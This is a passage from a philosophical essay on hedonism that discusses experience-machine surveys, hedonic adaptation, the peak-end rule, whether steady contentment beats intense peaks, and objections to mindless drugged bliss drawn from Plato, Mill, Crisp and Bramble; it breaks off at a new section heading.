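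Weijers later tested the effect of relationships directly. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), he told 140 Americans about a permanent place in a machine that would make their experiences much more enjoyable and free them from illness and disability. They would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people, but no real people. He asked what would be best for them, ignoring any effects on others, and 42% said they should accept. He then told another 101 people the same story, but added that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact again. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

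Much of what people value about reality seems to be the other people in it. It would be odd to call this attachment a bias, because a man who would rather see his actual brother than have more fun with a perfect imitation understands his options. His preference doesn't support hedonism either, since the imitation would give him at least as much pleasure. Almost a third of the second group still preferred reality after everyone they loved had left it.

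Weijers also considers people who imagine that they are already in the machine. If they would stay because of their relationships there, and if that is reasonable, then they are treating relationships with simulated people as worth keeping, which is hard to reconcile with the view that contact with reality is what matters. He is right that this would weaken Nozick's argument, but it would not show that they want only pleasure. They might care more about the people they remember than about either pleasure or reality.

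### Choosing for a stranger

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that De Brigard's experiments replace one bias with its opposite. When people imagine that they are already in the machine, their preference for the status quo favours staying there. To avoid favouring either side, Weijers invented a stranger called Boris, who has spent half of his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked students to ignore the effects on everyone else and pick the option that would be best for Boris, and 55% chose the machine.

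That is a large change from the 16% who accepted Nozick's original offer. In his 2018 workshop talk, Weijers broke the change into steps by comparing versions that differed in fewer ways. Removing distracting details from Nozick's story added about 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of the participants added another 12, and saying that the stranger had already lived partly in the machine and partly in reality added 12 more. The last two steps were meant to reduce status quo bias, so by this measure the bias accounts for a little over half of the change.

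Most students thought the machine was better for Boris, which counts against the claim that hedonism conflicts with common sense. But 45% thought he would be better off without it, even though it offered him far more enjoyment without any harm that students were supposed to consider. Weijers concludes that the case gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

Rowland suggests that many of those who chose the machine were not hedonists. They may have thought that pleasure and reality are both good for Boris, but that in his case the extra pleasure was worth more. If people weigh the two goods this way, their choice will depend on how much of each they would get. This would explain why, in De Brigard's study, 87% preferred the machine to prison but only 50% preferred it to Monaco.

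### Two lives that feel the same

One way to test whether people value reality as well as pleasure is to compare two equally pleasant lives. Roger Crisp described such a pair in 2006. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, and shows courage and love. The other feels exactly the same at every moment but is spent in an experience machine. A hedonist must say that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them. Most of us find that hard to believe, although Crisp defends hedonism.

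Eden Lin has argued that this is the best way to use the machine in an argument. Because the two lives differ only in their connection to reality, nothing else can explain a difference in their value. Because we compare two complete lives from outside, neither is the status quo, and we do not have to predict what we would choose.

Rowland tested the idea by rewriting the story about Boris so that he would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose real life. The other eight chose the machine, but seven of them had either ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

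But participants could only tick "machine" or "real life", so they could not give the hedonist's answer, that the choice made no difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious flaw. Rowland had anticipated the complaint and asked participants to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself. If participants had seen no difference, they should also have split about equally between the two boxes, and they clearly did not.

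This is a fair reply to the complaint about the missing option, but a related problem remains. Suppose you are 95% sure that only pleasure matters. If the two lives are equally pleasant, you should still choose the real one, because you lose nothing and there is a 5% chance that reality makes Boris's life better. The encyclopedia calls this the freebie problem. So nearly everyone in a population of fairly confident hedonists could sensibly choose reality. Adding a third option might not help, because these people would have a reason to avoid it too.

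De Lazari-Radek and Singer offer another explanation of why the real life looks better. The novelist's readers enjoy her books and her discoveries help people, whereas the person in the machine benefits nobody. We may admire the real life for helping others and mistake that help for a benefit to the novelist. This explanation works less well for another of Nozick's examples, a person who is proud of his art and happy in his family, while the critics secretly laugh at him, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few parents would wish this life on a child, even if the child never found out, and their reluctance has little to do with whether the child would help others.

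Comparisons between lives that feel the same are therefore better at showing that people value reality than at showing how much they value it. If reality made any difference to how well a life goes, hedonism about well-being would be false. But someone who values reality only slightly could still prefer a future with far more pleasure and no reality in it, just as the pluralist in the earlier example would have to accept the teacher's drug if it were strong enough.

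### From what people want to what is good

Even if most people still do not want constant pleasure after all these corrections, it doesn't follow that constant pleasure would be bad for them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, most people value wealth, but a person who does not care about it may not be making a mistake. Nozick avoided this inference too. He thought that we want reality because it matters, rather than the other way around, and that our refusal to plug in is a sign of this.

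Refusals are stronger evidence against hedonism the more surprising they would be if hedonism were true. We should expect many people to refuse Nozick's original offer even if only pleasure were good for them, because people tend to prefer the status quo, worry that the machine will break and feel loyal to their families. The 84% who refused are therefore weak evidence against hedonism. The 45% who thought that Boris should give up a much more enjoyable life are harder for a hedonist to explain, because Weijers had removed most of these other reasons for refusing.

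One hedonistic explanation is that people refuse the machine because they find the thought of it unpleasant. Matthew Silverstein has argued that pleasure shapes all our desires, including our desire for reality. If so, a person who turns down the machine is still acting on a motive that pleasure created. His argument relies on a form of psychological hedonism, which faces serious counterexamples, possibly including these refusals. A weaker version is more plausible. Dread of the machine could outweigh the thought of the bliss to come, just as people put off going to the dentist even though they know it would spare them pain later.

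Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argued in 2009 that when we react to a strange story, we cannot see what produced the reaction, and thinking harder may not reveal it. The explanations people write on a survey form may be guesses. Evolution could well have given us a horror of being cut off from our surroundings, since an animal that ignored them would soon die, and we would feel that horror whether or not being cut off was bad in itself. Like other arguments from evolution, however, this one casts the same doubt on our attraction to pleasure, unless Rawlette is right that we feel the goodness of pleasure directly.

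The wording of the question also matters. Nozick asked readers whether they would plug in to the experience machine, while Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, or for the participants themselves. Answers to Weijers's question are judgements about well-being, so they are more relevant than choices. But people can misjudge what is good for them, just as they can choose badly.

Smith doubts that any survey can settle the matter, because people filling in a form are not in the same state of mind as someone facing the tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may be an advantage, since a calm person is likely to judge better than a frightened one. That seems right about fear, but being calm does not make up for a lack of experience. Weijers told participants to imagine that they had already tried a machine and remembered it as remarkable, but imagining such a memory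 is not the same as having it. People who have never felt months of intense pleasure may underestimate how good it would be, or fail to foresee what they would miss.

Desire theorists think preferences determine what is good for a person, rather than just being evidence of it. On their view, constant pleasure in a tank would be bad for someone who wants to live in the real world, but could be very good for someone who doesn't care about that. Their theory also makes present-day surveys a poor guide to the distant future. If designers had made the minds living then want nothing but pleasure, we could learn from the 5.3% in Inglis's study what students at one university thought of such a world, but very little about whether its inhabitants were getting what they wanted.

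## Is steady contentment better than intense peaks?

People who want some gaps in their pleasure could be right that a life feels better that way, if strong pleasures fade quickly or make the quieter ones that follow less enjoyable. Psychologists have studied both possibilities since the 1970s, but people have debated whether contentment is better than intense pleasure since ancient Greece.

### The leaking jars

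In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues with Callicles, who thinks people should let their appetites grow as large as possible and then satisfy them. Socrates asks him to imagine two men who store wine, honey and milk in jars. One man's jars are sound, so once he has filled them he can stop worrying. The other man's jars leak, and he must keep refilling them day and night or suffer terribly. Callicles prefers the second life because, he says, the man with full jars has no pleasure left and lives like a stone. Socrates then asks about a man who has an itch and can scratch it for the rest of his life, and Callicles has to agree that this man would live pleasantly too.

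Socrates relies on the fact that some pleasures depend on a lack. A thirsty man enjoys drinking only until his thirst is gone. A heroin user who has developed tolerance is like someone whose jar leaks more and more. But Plato himself recognised in a later dialogue that we can enjoy some things, such as pleasant smells and learning, without first suffering from the lack of them.

Epicurus, who taught in Athens about eighty years after Plato wrote the *Gorgias*, was a hedonist who preferred the steady contentment that the sound jars in that dialogue represent. He distinguished the pleasure of drinking when thirsty from the settled pleasure of not being thirsty, and thought the best condition was to be free of bodily pain and mental disturbance. He held that pleasure reaches its limit once all pain has gone, and that luxuries can vary it without increasing it. His rivals the Cyrenaics, followers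 of Aristippus of Cyrene, thought of pleasure as a gentle movement that a person feels in the present. They valued a happy life only for the particular pleasures in it, and they compared Epicurus's painless state to being asleep.

If Epicurus was right, a comfortable and untroubled person already has as much pleasure as anyone can have at any one time, and hedonium could improve on a world of such people only by containing more minds. The case of the German patient makes this hard to believe. One extra volt took him from feeling normal to feeling as if he were high on drugs. It also removed the last of the patient's anxiety, which Epicurus could offer as the explanation, but relief from ordinary anxiety doesn't usually feel like that. It seems more likely that there are pleasures above contentment and that the problem is making them last.

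### Getting used to good and bad fortune

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a change in feeling after the event that caused it, even if the new condition lasts. A pay rise is exciting in the first month and ordinary by the sixth. Dignum, Geerlofs and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, use a simple formula for this in a computer simulation of income and well-being. Each person has an adaptation level, the income they are used to, and responds to the gap between that level and their actual income. The level then moves towards the income:

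*new adaptation level = α × last income + (1 − α) × last adaptation level*

Suppose a woman is used to €100 a month and starts getting €120. If α, her speed of adaptation, is 0.5, the gap between what she gets and what she is used to is €20 in the first month, €10 in the second and €5 in the third. If α is 0.1, the gap is still more than €16 in the third month. In both cases the gap eventually shrinks to almost nothing, and she returns to her baseline.

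The best-known evidence that real people do this comes from a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and two colleagues. They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners also got less enjoyment than the comparison group from everyday pleasures such as eating breakfast or hearing a joke.

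Brickman's study does not prove that a fortune or a broken spine makes little long-term difference to happiness, although many writers have cited it as proof. With 22 winners, it could easily have missed a moderate gain in happiness, and the accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group. Greyling and Rossouw (2024), in *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, add that Brickman had no measurements from before the events. Without them, he could not show that anyone had returned to a baseline.

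By the 1990s some psychologists had concluded that adaptation was quick, complete and inevitable. Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and Christie Scollon revised this view in 2006. According to Dignum and colleagues' summary of the revisions, most people's baseline is above neutral, baselines differ from person to person, and one person can have different baselines for different parts of well-being. People also adapt at different speeds, and a baseline can change.

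Considerable evidence suggests that most people are above neutral. Diener and Diener (1996) describe most people as mildly happy and seldom elated. They cite positive reports from the poorest income group in one survey and from people with disabilities as severe as quadriplegia. The human default therefore seems closer to steady contentment than to misery or bliss.

Whether a person's baseline changes seems to depend on the event. Diener and colleagues, quoted in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*, report that people adapted completely to marriage but had not fully adapted to unemployment or severe disability even after many years. The largest recent study, *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* (Groß, Haffa and Möhring, 2026), also suggests that the event matters. It followed 98,224 people in two long-running surveys,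 one Australian and one German, and compared people with their own usual level instead of with one another. Events that a person's own behaviour partly shapes, such as divorce and losing a job, predicted lower life satisfaction one and two years later, while events outside a person's control, such as bereavement, had no consistent effect after two years.

Self-blame may not be why divorce seems to hurt for longer than a death in the family. Lower life satisfaction also predicted later divorces and job losses, so some of the people who went through them were probably already in trouble. Life satisfaction can also stay low after daily feelings have recovered, as may have happened to the unemployed people in the time-use study that Haybron cites.

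Other studies find that events have small or brief effects on well-being. *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence* found that changes in the number of bad events had a negligible effect on teenage twins' later well-being. Radjenovic, Rupprecht and Nikitin (2025), in *Navigating life's twists and turns*, asked 6,688 adults, mostly in Germany, about the most important event of their last two years. Those whose event had ended longer ago reported slightly better moods (a correlation of 0.08), but the study compared different people at one time rather than following the same people. Greyling and Rossouw scored the mood of tweets from ten countries and found that it returned to its earlier level in the second week after a lockdown began and in the third week after Russia invaded Ukraine. None of the ten countries was fighting in that war, and people may have started tweeting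 about other things.

Adaptation is therefore common but incomplete. This matters to the choice between contentment and peaks because ordinary days can be made better in a lasting way, while the pleasure of a rare triumph, such as winning a prize, tends to fade as people get used to it.

### Better than expected

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, studied how feelings rise and fall over minutes. They put 26 people in a brain scanner and gave them 150 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, participants used a slider to answer "How happy are you right now?" The average player's money grew from £20 to about £28.50, but their happiness went from 60 to 54 out of 100, a change small enough to be due to chance.

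Three things about recent rounds predicted how people felt: the certain sums they had taken, the average payoff of the gambles they had chosen, and their prediction errors. A prediction error is the difference between what a person gets and what they expected. Someone who bets on a coin toss for £2 or nothing expects £1 on average, so a win is a prediction error of +£1 and a loss one of −£1. In simplified form, the model is

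*happiness now = w₀ + w₁ × certain sums + w₂ × expected payoffs + w₃ × prediction errors*

where *w₀* is a constant for each person and the other weights show how much each kind of event matters. The last three terms add up all the rounds so far, but older rounds count for less. For each round that passes, the model multiplies an event's effect by a forgetting factor, which averaged 0.61. A pound won five rounds ago therefore had about 8% of the effect of a pound just won.

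All three weights were positive, and prediction errors mattered more than expected payoffs. Suppose *w₂* is 1 and *w₃* is 2, which are invented values in the right order. A prize of 10 then has these immediate effects:

| Expected prize | Prize received | Effect on happiness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |

If the same prize came every day, a person would soon learn to expect it, and its effect would fall from 20 to 10. To keep feeling the thrill of the first day, they would need prizes that kept exceeding their expectations. But the effect would not fall to zero, because in this model people also enjoy what they expect. A reliable supply of good things would keep them happier than they would be without it, though by less than at first.

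Rutledge and colleagues did not test this kind of learning, because they displayed the odds and kept them fixed. They suggest that people who kept updating their expectations would adapt to lasting changes, which is consistent with the research on life events. The rest of the model has held up well. It fitted the ratings from 18,420 people who played a similar game on their phones. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a preregistered study from 2021 that mostly confirmed the results. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, a more recent paper, again found that surprises outweighed expected payoffs in four sets of gambling data.

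The size of the reward may matter less than the model implies. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on races between two cars. The players could see how many points they would win with each car, but they had to learn from experience which car usually won. Their average happiness was about 64 after a win and 35 after a loss. Happiness depended on how surprising the win was and hardly at all on how many points it brought, although the players considered the points when choosing a car. Perhaps people enjoy finding out that they chose correctly more than they enjoy the reward.

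These experiments used small prizes, lasted about an hour or less, and studied how events produce feelings. An electrode that produced enjoyment directly might bypass expectations, and then its effect would not depend on surprise. The enjoyment could still wear off for other reasons, including the opposing reaction that Solomon and Corbit proposed.

### Often happy or intensely happy

If big pleasures are hard to sustain, people who have many small ones may be better off. In 1991 the American psychologists Ed Diener, Ed Sandvik and William Pavot argued that happiness consists of feeling good often and bad seldom, and that the strength of the good feelings contributes little. They had three groups, of 42, 62 and 107 people, record their moods for six to eight weeks. They then calculated how often each person's good feelings outweighed the bad, and how strong the good feelings were at those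 times.

How often people felt good predicted their self-reported happiness roughly twice as well as how intensely they felt good. A few unusual participants illustrate the difference. Seven felt good more than 80% of the time but only slightly or somewhat intensely, and they rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average. Three others felt good very intensely but less than half of the time, and their average was 3.0.

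A hedonist who multiplies intensity by duration should hesitate before accepting this. The psychologists were predicting people's answers to questionnaires, which need not match the total pleasure in their lives. They also found that people remember how often they felt good much better than how strongly they felt it. Participants in one study guessed that they were happy 72% of the time, and their later records showed 78%, but their guesses about intensity were almost double the recorded figures. A questionnaire may miss intense pleasure because people cannot report it accurately.

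Extreme pleasure was also rare. In one sample, people reported it on only 2.6% of 5,586 days. Studies of people who feel extreme pleasure so rarely can't show how someone would fare if they felt it for a week every month, just as a study of people who drink one or two glasses of wine can't show the effects of drinking ten.

The psychologists gave other reasons to be wary of peaks. People who felt the strongest pleasure when happy also tended to feel the strongest displeasure when unhappy, with a correlation of 0.80. Caring a great deal about a job or a football team would produce this pattern, but so would a sensitive nervous system. If the cause is a sensitive nervous system, giving up the intense pleasures might not reduce the displeasure.

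An experiment by their colleague Richard Smith suggests that a peak can also make other events look worse. He showed students a set of 15 quiz marks from a hard course and asked how happy each mark would make them, on an 11-point scale. Some students' sets included a single perfect mark of 50, which they thought would make them extremely happy, at 9.9. These students rated a mark of 30 at 6.8 and a mark of 10 at 1.8, compared with 7.4 and 2.6 among students whose set had no 50. If the other 14 marks each lost about 0.7 points, the total loss would be around 10 points, about as much as the perfect mark added. The students were only imagining their marks, though, and people are often wrong about what will make them happy.

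The psychologist Allen Parducci had predicted this effect. On his theory, people judge each experience against the range of their other experiences, so a new high point makes everything below it less satisfying. The exception is a high point that comes often, because most of the person's experiences would then be near the top of the range, where they are most satisfying. On this theory, regular holidays that are nearly perfect would be better than one perfect holiday in an otherwise dull life.

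### Do mood swings matter in themselves?

In a 2013 study, June Gruber and colleagues followed 244 Americans for two weeks and asked 2,391 French adults to reconstruct a single day. In both groups, people whose positive emotions varied more were less satisfied with their lives. In the American group, they were also more anxious and depressed. The researchers concluded that the stability of positive emotion mattered even after accounting for how good people felt on average.

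A larger analysis casts doubt on this. In *Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information*, Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues combined 15 studies in which 1,777 people repeatedly recorded their feelings in daily life. They calculated 16 measures of each person's emotions, including the averages of positive and negative feeling and how much each varied. Then they tested how well different sets of measures predicted the well-being of people left out of the calculation. The table shows how much of the difference in well-being between people each set could predict.

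| Outcome | Average feelings only | Averages and variability | Best choice from all 16 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| Depressive symptoms | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Borderline symptoms | 21% | 28% | 27% |

Once the researchers knew how good and bad people felt on average, knowing how much their moods swung didn't help predict life satisfaction or depression. Much of the apparent harm of variability may come from how rating scales work. People who almost never feel bad rate their sadness and anger near the bottom of the scale, so those ratings have little room to vary. More variable ratings of negative feelings are therefore partly a sign that someone feels bad more often.

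Borderline personality disorder, which involves rapid mood changes and unstable relationships, is an exception. Variability improved the prediction by seven percentage points, perhaps because unstable mood is one of the symptoms the questionnaires cover.

Lapate and Heller, in *Context matters for affective chronometry*, replied that the timing of emotions has to be studied in context. This seems reasonable, since a collapse in mood means something different at a funeral than on an uneventful day, but adds the same amount to a person's variability in either case. Their point doesn't settle whether steadiness is worth pursuing in itself. All of these studies, including Gruber's, measured feelings and well-being at about the same time, so none can show that calming someone's moods would improve their life.

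### Variety and interruption

A steady life can still be varied. Someone could stay at the same level of enjoyment all week by cooking on Monday, playing football on Tuesday and going to the cinema on Wednesday. According to one theory of adaptation, this should sustain enjoyment better than doing the same thing every day, because people are slower to get used to experiences that vary and surprise them.

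Gladstone, Ruberton and colleagues (2024), in *Does variety in hedonic spending improve happiness?*, looked for this effect in the bank records of 527 British customers. They gave customers a higher score for spreading their spending on pleasure across more categories, and more evenly. Customers with more varied spending were slightly more satisfied with their lives. The correlation was 0.12, which accounts for less than 2% of the differences in satisfaction. The effect might also run the other way, since cheerful people may be more inclined to try things.

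In experiments published in 2008, the marketing researchers Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis found that people enjoyed a massage more if it stopped briefly in the middle, although most people would rather not have a pleasant experience interrupted. The break seemed to undo some of their adaptation to the massage. A break also made an annoying noise more annoying when it came back.

These results give some support to people who want gaps in their pleasure, but very little to the idea that people need to suffer. Participants in Nelson and Meyvis's study had a painless break between the two halves of a massage. If a short pause or a change of activity is enough, a person could keep most of the freshness in their life while moving between different good things.

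### Two months with the same total

Imagine two months, with each day scored for how pleasant it is. In the steady month, all 30 days are at 5. In the month with peaks, 25 days are at 3 and five are at 15, and the last day is one of the ordinary ones. The totals are

*steady month: 30 × 5 = 150*

*month with peaks: (25 × 3) + (5 × 15) = 75 + 75 = 150*

The scores describe how each day feels, so they already include any effects of contrast and adaptation. If the great days made the others duller, that is part of why the others score 3. A hedonist should therefore consider the months equally good, leaving aside their effects on later months.

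Looking back, people would probably prefer intense peaks to steady contentment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues found that people remembering an episode give most weight to its most intense moment and its end, and very little to how long it lasted. In their 1993 experiment, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant but less so. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and some more.

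A simple version of this peak-end rule averages the best moment and the last:

*steady month: (5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5*

*month with peaks: (15 + 3) ÷ 2 = 9*

So the month with peaks would seem nearly twice as good in memory. If it had ended on one of its great days, it would score 15. The rule also implies that four of the five great days add nothing to the remembered score. A month with one day at 15 and 29 days at 3 has a total of only 102, but its remembered score is still 9 if it ends on a 3. Someone who planned their life by such memories would give up 48 units of pleasure without noticing the loss.

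Real memories of a month are probably less extreme. Most of the evidence for the rule comes from episodes that last minutes. When Simon Kemp and colleagues had students rate each day of a holiday, the best and last days were a rather poor guide to how happy the students remembered being. The days they found most memorable or unusual were a better guide. Dejonckheere's results also give some reason to doubt that great days have such a large effect on how people judge their lives. If they did, people with more variable moods should often be more satisfied than others with the same average mood. The data show no clear sign of that, although bad days also make moods vary, and few participants can have had months like the one with peaks.

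### Which self should decide?

Kahneman described the conflict as one between an experiencing self, which lives through each moment, and a remembering self, which keeps the story and makes the decisions. He asked people whether they would still choose the same holiday if they would afterward lose all their photographs and take a drug that erased their memories of it. Someone who would then swap a trek in the Himalayas for a week on a beach had apparently wanted the trek largely for the memories.

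On a hedonistic view, only the experiencing self's pleasures count, but remembering is itself an experience. If the five great days gave a person an extra 0.5 of pleasure on each day of the following month, they would add 15 to the total, giving the month with peaks the higher total. Looking forward to them could add more, but they could also do harm by making the next month seem flat. A hedonist has to count all of these effects, which differ from person to person, before saying that the months are equal.

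On the life-satisfaction account of happiness, the remembering self's judgment carries more weight, because people have to draw on memory to evaluate their lives. A mountaineer may be right to say that one summit was worth a month of cold and boredom. She cares about having climbed the mountain, and she couldn't work out whether it was worth it by adding up how good or bad each day felt.

The cold-water experiment shows why we shouldn't rely on memory alone to judge how pleasant something was. People chose the longer trial because they had a false impression of which trial was worse, not because they had thought it over and wanted more pain. Most of them would presumably have changed their minds if they had seen a graph of their own discomfort. But the experiencing self can't judge either, since it has only the present moment and nothing to compare it with. The best judge is probably the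 person who remembers, with an accurate diary to correct her. If she knows that both months total 150 and still prefers the one with the great days, she isn't mistaken about pleasure but also cares about something else.

### A mostly contented life

For most people, the evidence favours feeling mildly good on nearly all days, with variety and with peaks that are frequent or modest enough not to spoil the rest. It also suggests improving the bad days first. Lifting a day from slightly unpleasant to slightly pleasant raises the share of time a person feels good, which predicts reported happiness well, while lifting a good day to an ecstatic one does not change that share. This advice rests mainly on correlations. People who often feel good may also have better health or kinder families, which could be why they say they are happy. The experiments on surprise, contrast and interruption are better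 evidence about causes, but they lasted minutes and dealt with small pleasures.

Steadiness may be worth more to some people than to others. In the car races, players' happiness averaged 55 when the better car stayed the same and 50 when it kept changing, partly because they made better choices when it stayed the same. The gap was larger among players with more symptoms of depression. People prone to mania have a more obvious reason to be careful with peaks, since an unusually good week can be the start of an illness. But these studies give no reason to think that a cheerful person who loves opera or rock climbing would benefit from giving it up.

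The case for contentment also depends on limits to pleasure. The steady month and the month with peaks are equal because both totals were set at 150, and human brains impose a similar limit by getting used to things. If a technique could keep a person at 15 for all 30 days, the total would be 450, and a hedonist who rejects Epicurus's ceiling would have no reason to prefer either of the original months to that one.

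## What would be missing from drugged, mindless bliss?

Suppose a drug could keep a woman's pleasure at 15 every day of the month without causing tolerance or craving. If she could still think, work and see her friends, it would be hard to say what she had lost. In mindless bliss she would feel just as good, but she would hardly think, would know nothing about her friends and could not decide to stop.

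### The life of a mollusc

In Plato's *Philebus*, Protarchus says that if he enjoyed the greatest pleasures all his life, he would need nothing else. Socrates asks him to imagine having those pleasures without a mind. With no memory, Protarchus couldn't recall that he had ever enjoyed anything. With no true opinions, he couldn't think that he was enjoying himself even while he was. With no power of calculation, he couldn't look forward to enjoying himself tomorrow. Socrates says this would be the life of a mollusc, and Protarchus has no answer. Socrates assumes that the good must be sufficient, so that a person who had it would lack nothing. If a life of pure pleasure lacks something, then pleasure can't be the good.

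A hedonist can say that Protarchus conceded too soon, since a person can enjoy something without knowing it. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), Ben Bramble borrows Daniel Haybron's example of people who have lived so long with a whining refrigerator that they no longer hear it. When it stops, they notice the silence and then a headache, and realise that the noise had been bothering them all along. If an experience can be unpleasant without a person's knowing it, an experience can presumably also be pleasant without a person's knowing it. Protarchus would still lose memory and anticipation, which give people a good deal of pleasure, but Socrates offered him the greatest pleasures from the start, and these should more than make up for the loss.

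Protarchus also turns down a life of perfect knowledge and memory with no pleasure or pain. In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2003) describes a modern version of this life, in which a woman writes a great novel, makes scientific advances and has all the virtues, but takes no pleasure in any of it. He doubts that her life has any value for her. If he is right, achievement and knowledge are worth nothing to a person without pleasure. But that doesn't show that pleasure is worth much without a mind. Protarchus's two refusals fit a hybrid view, on which people need both, at least as well as they fit hedonism.

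In his last illness, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers that dulled his mind, because he would rather think in torment. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, takes this example from the philosopher James Griffin and points out that Freud could have made this choice while believing that only experiences matter, since thinking is itself an experience. So without appealing to anything outside the mind, a critic of mindless bliss can say that a person who feels only pleasure is missing other good experiences, such as following an argument.

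Hedonists could reply that Freud made himself worse off for something he cared about more than his own good, as parents sometimes do for their children. That is possible, but then Freud was mistaken if he thought that being able to think was better for him.

### Haydn, lemonade and Jane Austen

Crisp imagines a choice between Haydn's life and the life of an oyster that feels about as much pleasure as a person floating very drunk in a warm bath. If the oyster lives long enough to exceed Haydn's total pleasure, a person in mindless bliss, whose pleasures are far stronger, would exceed it much sooner. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people would choose Haydn's life over an oyster's life of any length.

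Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, but he thought hedonists could agree that mindless bliss would lack something, because some pleasures are higher in quality than others. By his test, one pleasure is higher than another if competent judges who have experienced both would not give it up for any quantity of the other that they could enjoy.

Critics have long presented Mill with a dilemma. If a higher pleasure is higher because it is more pleasant, it is only more intense or longer, and enough of the lower pleasure should match it. If it is higher for some other reason, such as being nobler, something besides pleasantness makes it valuable, and Mill has abandoned hedonism. He could say that nobility makes an experience more pleasant and only the pleasantness counts, but then it is puzzling why nobility should not count in its own right.

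Crisp tries to defend Mill with the example of a woman drinking lemonade on a hot day. She prefers it to tepid water because it is cool and sweet, so quality matters even to simple pleasures. She has also just read *Pride and Prejudice*, and says that no amount of lemonade could give her as much enjoyment. She enjoyed the novel's wit, sentences and characters, and lemonade has none of these. On this reading, Mill is only describing a richer kind of enjoyment, and enjoyment is still the only thing that is good for her.

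That may keep Mill a hedonist, but it makes pleasures very hard to add up. Imagine a hundred pleasures in order, from *Pride and Prejudice* down to lemonade, each slightly less rich than the one before. If enough of each pleasure could make up for the one above it, then enough lemonade could make up for the novel. If no amount of lemonade could, then somewhere in the list there must be two neighbours, perhaps a good detective story and a slightly worse one, where no amount of the second could make up for the first. That is hard to believe, though Rachels could avoid it by denying that "better than" is transitive.

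Mill's test also gives an awkward result for drugs, because many people who have tried both novels and heroin choose heroin. Mill thought that people who settle for lower pleasures have usually lost the capacity for higher ones, often because they had no time or opportunity to use it. This is probably true of some heroin users, and people can also want a drug more than they like it, which is another reason to distrust their choice. But if choosing the lower pleasure is enough to disqualify a judge, no choice could count against Mill's view.

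Crisp then has the angel improve its offer by changing the soul's desires. Even knowing both lives well, the soul will want the oyster's pleasures much more than Haydn's, and will go on wanting them strongly throughout its life as an oyster. In the 2003 version of his paper, Crisp holds that the more strongly people desire an experience while having it, the more they enjoy it. He therefore accepts that the oyster's life would now be better for the soul. He suggests that we find this hard to accept because we judge by our own preference for a life like Haydn's, or because we think creativity is valuable in itself.

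A drug that made people love its effects would do the same as the angel, so on this account mindless bliss could easily be better than Haydn's life. The published version, *Hedonism reconsidered* (Crisp, 2006), instead defends a felt-quality theory. On that theory, the angel would have to change how the oyster's life feels as well as what the soul wants.

### More of the same

Bramble thinks a hedonist can reject the oyster's life without giving up any part of hedonism. He distinguishes how noticeable a pleasure is from how pleasant it is. An orgasm is easy to notice, but it may be no more pleasant than it seems. The pleasures of love and learning build up slowly, spread through a person's whole experience and depend on attending to something other than the pleasure, so they may be much greater than they seem. He admits that these are generalisations. Even if they are true, someone could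 try to design a drug that produced the feeling of love.

Bramble also argues that a purely repeated pleasure, one that feels no different from pleasures a person has already had, adds nothing in itself to how well their life goes. On this view, if a man feels exactly the same bliss every day for 10,000 days, the last 9,999 give him nothing more. This objection to mindless bliss appeals only to pleasure, and it applies however strong the drug is.

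One odd consequence of the claim is that someone who enjoys the same coffee every morning would get no benefit from it after the first cup. Bramble replies that the pleasure is rarely exactly the same twice, and that repeated pleasures are useful because they refresh us and keep us going until new ones come along.

The consequences for pain are worse. In *Passé Pains*, Bramble argues that repeated pains do no further harm in themselves either. He uses this to explain why frequent flyers stop minding turbulence and why people get used to giving blood. But suppose a prisoner must choose between one day of torture and a thousand identical days, with his memory erased every night so that he never grows more desperate. On Bramble's view, the thousand days would be no worse for him. Bramble thinks this kind of result becomes easier to accept once we carefully imagine pain that doesn't change at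 all, but I doubt that many prisoners would be indifferent between the two options.

Timmerman and Pereira (2019), in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*, turn this into a dilemma. If repetition cancels the value of pleasure but not the harm of pain, Bramble has to treat the two differently, which is implausible. If it cancels both, a life of eternal pleasure can be no better than one of eternal suffering. For example, two people might feel the same pleasures and the same pains in their first year. After that, one repeats only the pleasures forever, and the other repeats only the pains. Neither then feels anything new, so Bramble would have to call their lives equally good.

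His claim would not even rule out most of the futures that people find repellent. A designer could avoid repetition by varying the drug from day to day. The claim is also only about repetition within one life, so it doesn't apply to hedonium made up of countless brief minds, each feeling its pleasure for the first time.

### Joy without discovery

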